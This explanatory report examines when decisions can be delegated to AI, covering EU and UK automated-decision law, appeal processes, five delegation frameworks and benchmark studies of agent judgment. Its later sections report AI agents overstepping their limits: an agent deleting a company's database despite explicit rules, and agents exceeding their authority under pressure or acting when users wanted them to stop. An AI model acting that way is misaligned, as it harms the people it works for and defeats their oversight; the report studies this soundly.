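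Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness, to be designed so that people can oversee and override them. This helps an applicant only indirectly, since the overseer normally works for the bank. The requirement also doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws cover. One reason was a lack of technical standards. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

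Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Unlike Article 22, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, although Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* quotes a recital that refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. Article 86 contains no right of appeal and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation.

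The start date of Article 86 is unclear. The omnibus doesn't postpone it, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that obligations the amendments don't address keep their dates. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But a bank could argue that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it has no high-risk system to explain yet. The bank could also cite an amended provision that applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. Until a court settles this, an applicant is safer relying on the GDPR.

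The GDPR may change too. A separate proposal to amend it was still in the legislative process in July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

The United Kingdom has already loosened its rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. Restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British applicants therefore depend more than before on how well the appeal process works.

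### Who appeals, and who listens

A right to appeal does little for people who don't use it. KFF, a US health policy research group, found that Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans, fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of the denials, yet 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so most of the other denials may have been right. But if one in ten of them was wrong, about 280,000 errors went uncorrected.

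Appeals also favour people with time, money and confidence. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 well-off applicants and 100 poor ones. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second appeal, and half of the appeals succeed, the bank corrects 20 errors for the well-off and 5 for the poor. Appeals have reduced the number of errors but created a gap between the groups. Abolishing appeals would close the gap only by leaving 25 more people with wrong refusals, so the gap is a reason to add other protections, such as letting charities and unions appeal on people's behalf. The bank could also recheck similar refusals whenever an appeal succeeds.

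Reviewers may also defer to the model, as people who approve AI decisions often do. An appeal makes this easier to resist because it comes with a specific objection and sometimes new evidence. The bank could have the reviewer read these before she sees the model's score. An independent panel could decide a random sample of appeals again to check that she isn't rejecting nearly everything.

### AI help with appeals

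AI models could make appeals much easier. In a few minutes, a model can explain a refusal, find the relevant rule, list the documents to send and draft the letter. This should most help people who can't afford a lawyer or don't write well in the official language. With this help, someone who received a Robodebt notice might have quickly realised that the department had averaged their income. They would still have needed their old payslips, and a model can't supply evidence that the institution withholds.

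If appealing takes almost no effort, more people will appeal, including people with weak cases. In the earlier example, 30 wrongly refused applicants and 70 others appealed, and review reduced the number of errors. If AI help led all 1,000 to appeal, the same reviewer would make far more errors than she corrected. She would also have a tenth of the time for each case, and she could no longer infer much from good writing about how much effort an applicant had made. The help would do more good if it included a warning to people who had no case, but a company that charges per appeal has little reason to provide one.

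Institutions will be tempted to use AI to answer the extra appeals, which could work for simple factual errors, such as a misread payslip. It is riskier when someone objects to the rule itself, or when the model reviewing the appeal is prone to the same errors as the model that made the decision and so confirms it. Alfrink and colleagues report the view that a challenge requires a real exchange of arguments, including about why a decision is justified, and that institutions therefore can't fully automate their replies. Current models can discuss justifications at length, so the stronger objection is now that a model without the authority to change a rule can't act on a good argument against it.

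A better use of AI may be to sort appeals by what they have in common. If 400 people complain in the same month that a department averaged their income, a model can group the complaints and send them to someone with the power to suspend the averaging.

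## Rules that combine the conditions, and whether AI agents follow them

The conditions for delegating can conflict, so a bank that gives rejected applicants a good appeal process may still be unsure whether to let a model decide. A decision may be easy to check but impossible to undo, for example, or unimportant to the bank but serious for the applicant. Researchers and regulators have proposed rules for combining these conditions. Some conditions are vetoes, which rule out letting the AI act alone whatever else is true. Others only count for or against delegating, and a delegator can weigh them against each other.

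### Five rules compared

Lubars and Tan describe people's preferences about delegation, while four newer proposals advise on what to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues' list of task characteristics is meant mainly for people who build systems of AI agents. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose a test they call "justified delegation". MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from a research centre at MIT's business school, sorts a company's decisions by ambiguity and risk. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

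| Rule | What rules out the AI acting alone | What the delegator trades off | What capability does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubars and Tan | Nothing | Motivation, difficulty, risk and trust | Forms part of trust |
| Tomašev and colleagues | A result that nobody can verify | Cost, speed, quality, privacy and uncertainty | Helps decide which agent gets the task |
| Zhu and Cai | Failing any one of four requirements | How wide a range of tasks to allow | Is one of the four requirements |
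| MIT CISR | High ambiguity combined with high risk | Speed against oversight | Earns more autonomy as confidence grows |
| IMDA | High stakes or irreversibility | Remaining risk against benefits | Has to show in tests before deployment |

In Lubars and Tan's survey, risk had no statistically significant correlation with how much people would delegate. Risk covered how bad a failure would be, how likely it was and whether someone would have to answer for it. If people ignore stakes when they delegate, a rule that makes them consider stakes could help a lot. But risk may matter only when people distrust the AI, and a simple correlation might not show that.

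Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task characteristics: complexity, criticality (how bad a failure would be), uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much sensitive background the agent needs) and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of taste). The clearest veto is on unverifiable results, since under contract-first decomposition a delegator keeps splitting a task until she can check every part. She might trade off the other characteristics by paying more for an agent with a better record, or by withholding private data and accepting worse results. Taken literally, the veto would exclude a lot of useful work, such as logo design, because nobody can verify that a logo is compelling. For such tasks, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to state preferences and give feedback instead.

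Zhu and Cai define justified delegation as the largest class of tasks for which a system can show that it is competent, stays within limited authority, leaves evidence of its results and side effects, and can return to a safe state when its assumptions fail. The system includes the software that gives the model its tools and permissions, and the environment it acts in. The same model might therefore deserve wide authority over code in a test environment, where anyone can inspect and revert a change, but very little over a live bank account. They conclude that a more capable agent may deserve less authority than a narrow one if its actions are harder to verify. They offer the definition as a heuristic without thresholds, so two careful managers could apply it and reach opposite decisions.

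MIT CISR's grid, based on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer, so most judgment calls are highly ambiguous. A company automates decisions that are low in both ambiguity and risk. If only the risk is high, it automates within strict limits and people handle the exceptions. If only the ambiguity is high, employees experiment with AI and choose among its suggestions. If both are high, people lead. The grid's main weakness is that it includes reversibility in risk. A 20,000-euro payment that the bank can recall for two days might get the same rating as a 200-euro payment that nobody can recall, even though checking the account every evening would let the company recover only the larger one.

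IMDA's strictest advice is to require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its case study of Dayos, a business software company, shows how to put this into practice. Dayos scored each type of IT support ticket by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

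Scoring types of ticket takes much less work than scoring each ticket, but one type can include very different cases. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible. That is true when an employee has forgotten her password, but not when an impostor requests the reset and copies her files before anyone notices.

None of the five rules makes delegation depend on whether the people affected can appeal. Zhu and Cai come closest. They want those people to have notice, a way to object and a remedy, but they don't make this one of their four requirements. A benefits agency could therefore satisfy most of these rules with a system that gives people no practical way to dispute a debt.

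### An urgent decision that nobody can undo

Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain. A drug can dissolve the clot, but it works less well the longer doctors wait, and it can cause fatal bleeding. Suppose a small hospital has an AI model that is more accurate than its night doctor at deciding who should get the drug. Stakes and irreversibility count against letting the model decide alone, while its accuracy and the urgency count in favour.

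Under the IMDA framework, a person should approve the decision because it is irreversible and the framework lists healthcare as an example of a high-risk domain. This works if a doctor is at the bedside. If nobody can reach the doctor, one safeguard the framework suggests is to deny the action by default. The patient then goes untreated, which may also do permanent damage.

Tomašev and colleagues would give the model permission for this one task only, with human approval "where appropriate". They also say that urgent situations need responses planned in advance. The hospital can therefore decide beforehand what should happen if no doctor answers, but Tomašev and colleagues don't say what it should choose.

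Suppose that out of 1,000 patients the doctor alone would decide wrongly for 80 and the model for 40. If the doctor checks the model's recommendations, she catches 20 of its errors but wrongly overrules about 10 correct recommendations, which reduces the total from 40 errors to about 30, even though she is less accurate than the model. Suppose also that each minute of delay does as much harm as 2.5 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. The check is then worthwhile only if it takes less than about four minutes. Waiting 40 minutes for a doctor to drive in would prevent 10 wrong decisions but do as much harm as 100.

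With these numbers, the hospital should have the doctor approve the treatment if she can answer within four minutes, and otherwise let a nurse act on the model's recommendation. The model is equally accurate in both situations, so its accuracy alone doesn't determine how much authority it should have. Before adopting such a rule, the hospital would need good evidence of the model's error rate on its own patients, because there is no time to gather it during an urgent case.

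### Whether models notice what matters

Unlike a hospital planning for strokes, a general-purpose agent meets many situations that nobody planned for and must judge for itself when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this judgment with 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each has an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times.

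Of these scenarios, 96 form 48 matched pairs, with 12 pairs for each of four features. The two scenarios in a pair should differ only in that feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes to move a thumbnail to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other. The table shows how much less often models chose to act in the riskier version, in percentage points.

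| Feature | Riskier version | Range across the ten models | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The user asked for something narrower | 78 to 100 points less | 89 points less |
| Stakes | A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65 points less | 42 points less |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the action | 17 to 63 points less | 40 points less |
| Visibility | Other people will see the result | 2 points more to 17 points less | 8 points less |

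Models almost never did something the user hadn't asked for. The three computer science students who labelled the scenarios were more willing to allow this, and their votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53% when the request was narrower. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report them, and the agent proposes to move a meeting. Some users would be grateful and others annoyed, so three students' votes can't establish what the agent should do.

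The results for stakes and reversibility are much less reliable. Pochampally found that 13 of those 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without the flawed pairs, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks from 42 points to 12, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 grows from 65 to 100. The 11 sound pairs left for the two features together come from a handful of basic situations and are too few to rank the models by how well they respond to stakes.

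Many evaluations instead score how often a model agrees with human labels. To show what such a score can miss, Pochampally wrote a keyword rule. It asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, asks for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with the students' majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs (19%), while the models responded as intended in 46 to 71% of them.

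Comparing the rule with the models isn't fair, because Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios. But it shows that a system can score well without responding to most of the differences that matter. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement of any model, at 73.4%, and didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 stakes pairs. A company that chose its agent by this score could end up with one that is no more careful with a large payment than with a small one.

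Agreement scores also combine errors that affect users differently. When most of the students wanted the agent to stop, GPT-5.6 Sol acted anyway 55% of the time and Flash-Lite 20%. When they wanted it to act, Sol held back 19% of the time and Flash-Lite 29%. Flash-Lite is therefore better for someone who mainly wants to avoid unwanted actions, and Sol is better for someone who mainly wants to avoid needless questions. These rates also depend on how the researcher words the question. Across five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act shifted by up to 4 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B.

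### What they do when they have to act

In a second experiment, Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models no longer saw a proposed action, but they could always ask the user a question. All ten models asked the user less often when they had to act than when they judged a proposed action.

The models asked less often in their tasks than in their judgments, by 3 to 43 percentage points. Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of its tasks. The rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3% for Opus 4.8 and from 19.2% to 15.8% for Sol.

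The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the two settings differ in several ways. Some of the drop may be harmless, since a model that never sees a proposal to delete a file permanently might choose to move it to the trash instead. Still, a test in which models only judge proposed actions can make them look more careful than they are.

Models did far better with explicit rules. Pochampally gave three models cases in which a written policy settled whether to act or ask, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. Their few errors were all unnecessary questions. This is good news for organisations, because writing down a rule takes little effort. But these cases were short and artificial. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database in the middle of a longer job, even though the company had given it explicit safety rules.

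AuthorizationBench (2026), an anonymous paper that Pochampally summarises, tests agents on 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. Four models, each run with several kinds of agent software, exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, because the tasks come from known failures. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less often, but asking may not be the reason, since a more cautious agent would probably ask more often and overstep less.

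### Cost, pressure and outdated limits

Requiring approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo removes most of the overhead of these rules, which addresses the objection that they are too burdensome. Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks should skip their procedures altogether, because the overhead could outweigh the value of the task.

Agents can also get approval with fewer replies by asking one clear question at a time. When Pochampally answered agents' questions with a plain "yes, go ahead", the agents carried on after 97.5% of simple requests for permission, 75% of questions that mixed a request for permission with a request for information, and a third of questions about timing.

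A more serious objection is that agents ignore rules under pressure. In AuthorizationBench, they exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, so keeping attackers out is not enough. IMDA recommends enforcing limits in software rather than relying on the agent to remember instructions. In one of its case studies, a human resources director sets a payroll agent's limits before each monthly run, including which records it may use and the most it may pay in total. Secure hardware blocks anything beyond those limits. The agent can't exceed the total even under pressure, but it could still pay the wrong person within it.

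Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. A company that banned AI from deploying software in 2024 may still enforce the ban after models have become better at it than its engineers. Dayos plans to reconsider some of its forbidden tickets as safeguards improve. A company can make this easier by writing down, for each forbidden task, what evidence would lift the limit, such as an error rate below 0.1% on its own cases. If it set the limit because nobody could undo the action, adding a way to undo it may help more than a more accurate model would.

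### Widening permission with a track record

Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", under which a new agent starts with mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions. A good record loosens these limits, and a sudden drop in its reputation cancels its permissions automatically.

The error-free record an agent needs grows in proportion to the cost of an error. Suppose a company accepts an average loss of up to 5 euros per invoice. After 300 invoices without an error, it can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 1%, which is low enough for invoices where an error costs 500 euros. Where an error costs 5,000 euros, the rate must be below 0.1%, which takes 3,000 invoices without an error to establish, and where it costs 50,000 euros, the company needs 30,000 such invoices. It should therefore extend the agent's permission more slowly as the cost of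 an error rises.

The record must also come from similar cases. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. If it gets 99.9% of 990 easy tasks right and half of 10 hard ones, its overall success rate is 99.4%, which is almost no help in predicting whether it will get the next hard task right. Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate credentials for each kind of work. A company could also have the agent recommend what to do with large invoices while employees still decide, so that the agent builds a record on them before it has authority over them.

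A record can also become outdated. Zhu and Cai want companies to link results to the exact version of the model and its software, and to count the tasks an agent completed, declined, passed to a person or had to reverse. When the vendor releases a new version, the company can run it on old cases before giving it the previous version's permissions.

Some decisions are too rare to provide enough past cases for testing a model. A hospital can test a stroke model on thousands of past scans, but a company that makes five acquisitions a year would need 600 years to collect 3,000 of its own.
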